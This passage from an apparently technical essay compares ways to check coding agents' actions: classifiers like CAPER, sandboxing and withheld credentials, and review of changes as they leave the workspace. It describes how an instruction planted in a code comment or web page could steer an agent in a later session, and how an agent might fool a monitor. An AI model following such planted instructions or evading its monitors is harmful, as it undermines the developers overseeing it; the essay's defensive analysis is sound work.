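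The comment can also be harmful, because an agent that reads the code in a later session could follow an instruction in it, even though a compiler would ignore it. If the agent that made the changes had read a web page first, strict integrity labels would mark all three changes as untrusted, but the tool names and MCP hints would stay the same.

### Where to put the checks

One response is to classify actions in more detail, because the same command can be safe in one project and destructive in another. CAPER's results are good evidence that this can work for immediate effects, but the evidence is weaker for deferred ones. Only 64 of SABER's 682 tasks involved persistence, meaning changes that keep having an effect after the command ends. In CAPER's own test, the hidden harm was always an immediate deletion or overwrite. CAPER also has to run commands with the network off, since it can't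 take back anything that leaves the container, which limits its use for tasks that depend on outside services.

Another approach is to keep the categories simple and limit what the agent can reach. OpenAI advises users to adjust the sandbox when too many routine actions need review, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them. Noyan similarly argues that an agent can't misuse a password it doesn't have, however well it might fool a monitor. These limits don't depend on a person reading a prompt, which is an advantage given how people respond to prompts. But they don't cover programs outside the sandbox that run the agent's files later.

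Checking changes as they leave the workspace fits how many developers already work. In the practitioner survey, 73.9% said they manually review an agent's changes, and 52.3% said they check the result once the agent has finished. A single review also interrupts developers less than a prompt for each step, but a tired developer can skim a long list of changes as easily as a prompt. The review may also come too late if the developer runs the tests first, and it doesn't cover memory notes, which can influence the next session without leaving the machine.

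These approaches work best together. If later test runs and builds also happen in isolation, a team can reserve detailed classification for the few points where work leaves the isolated environment. Claude Code's commit rule is a good example, since the reviewer can consider a finished change and who is likely to read it.
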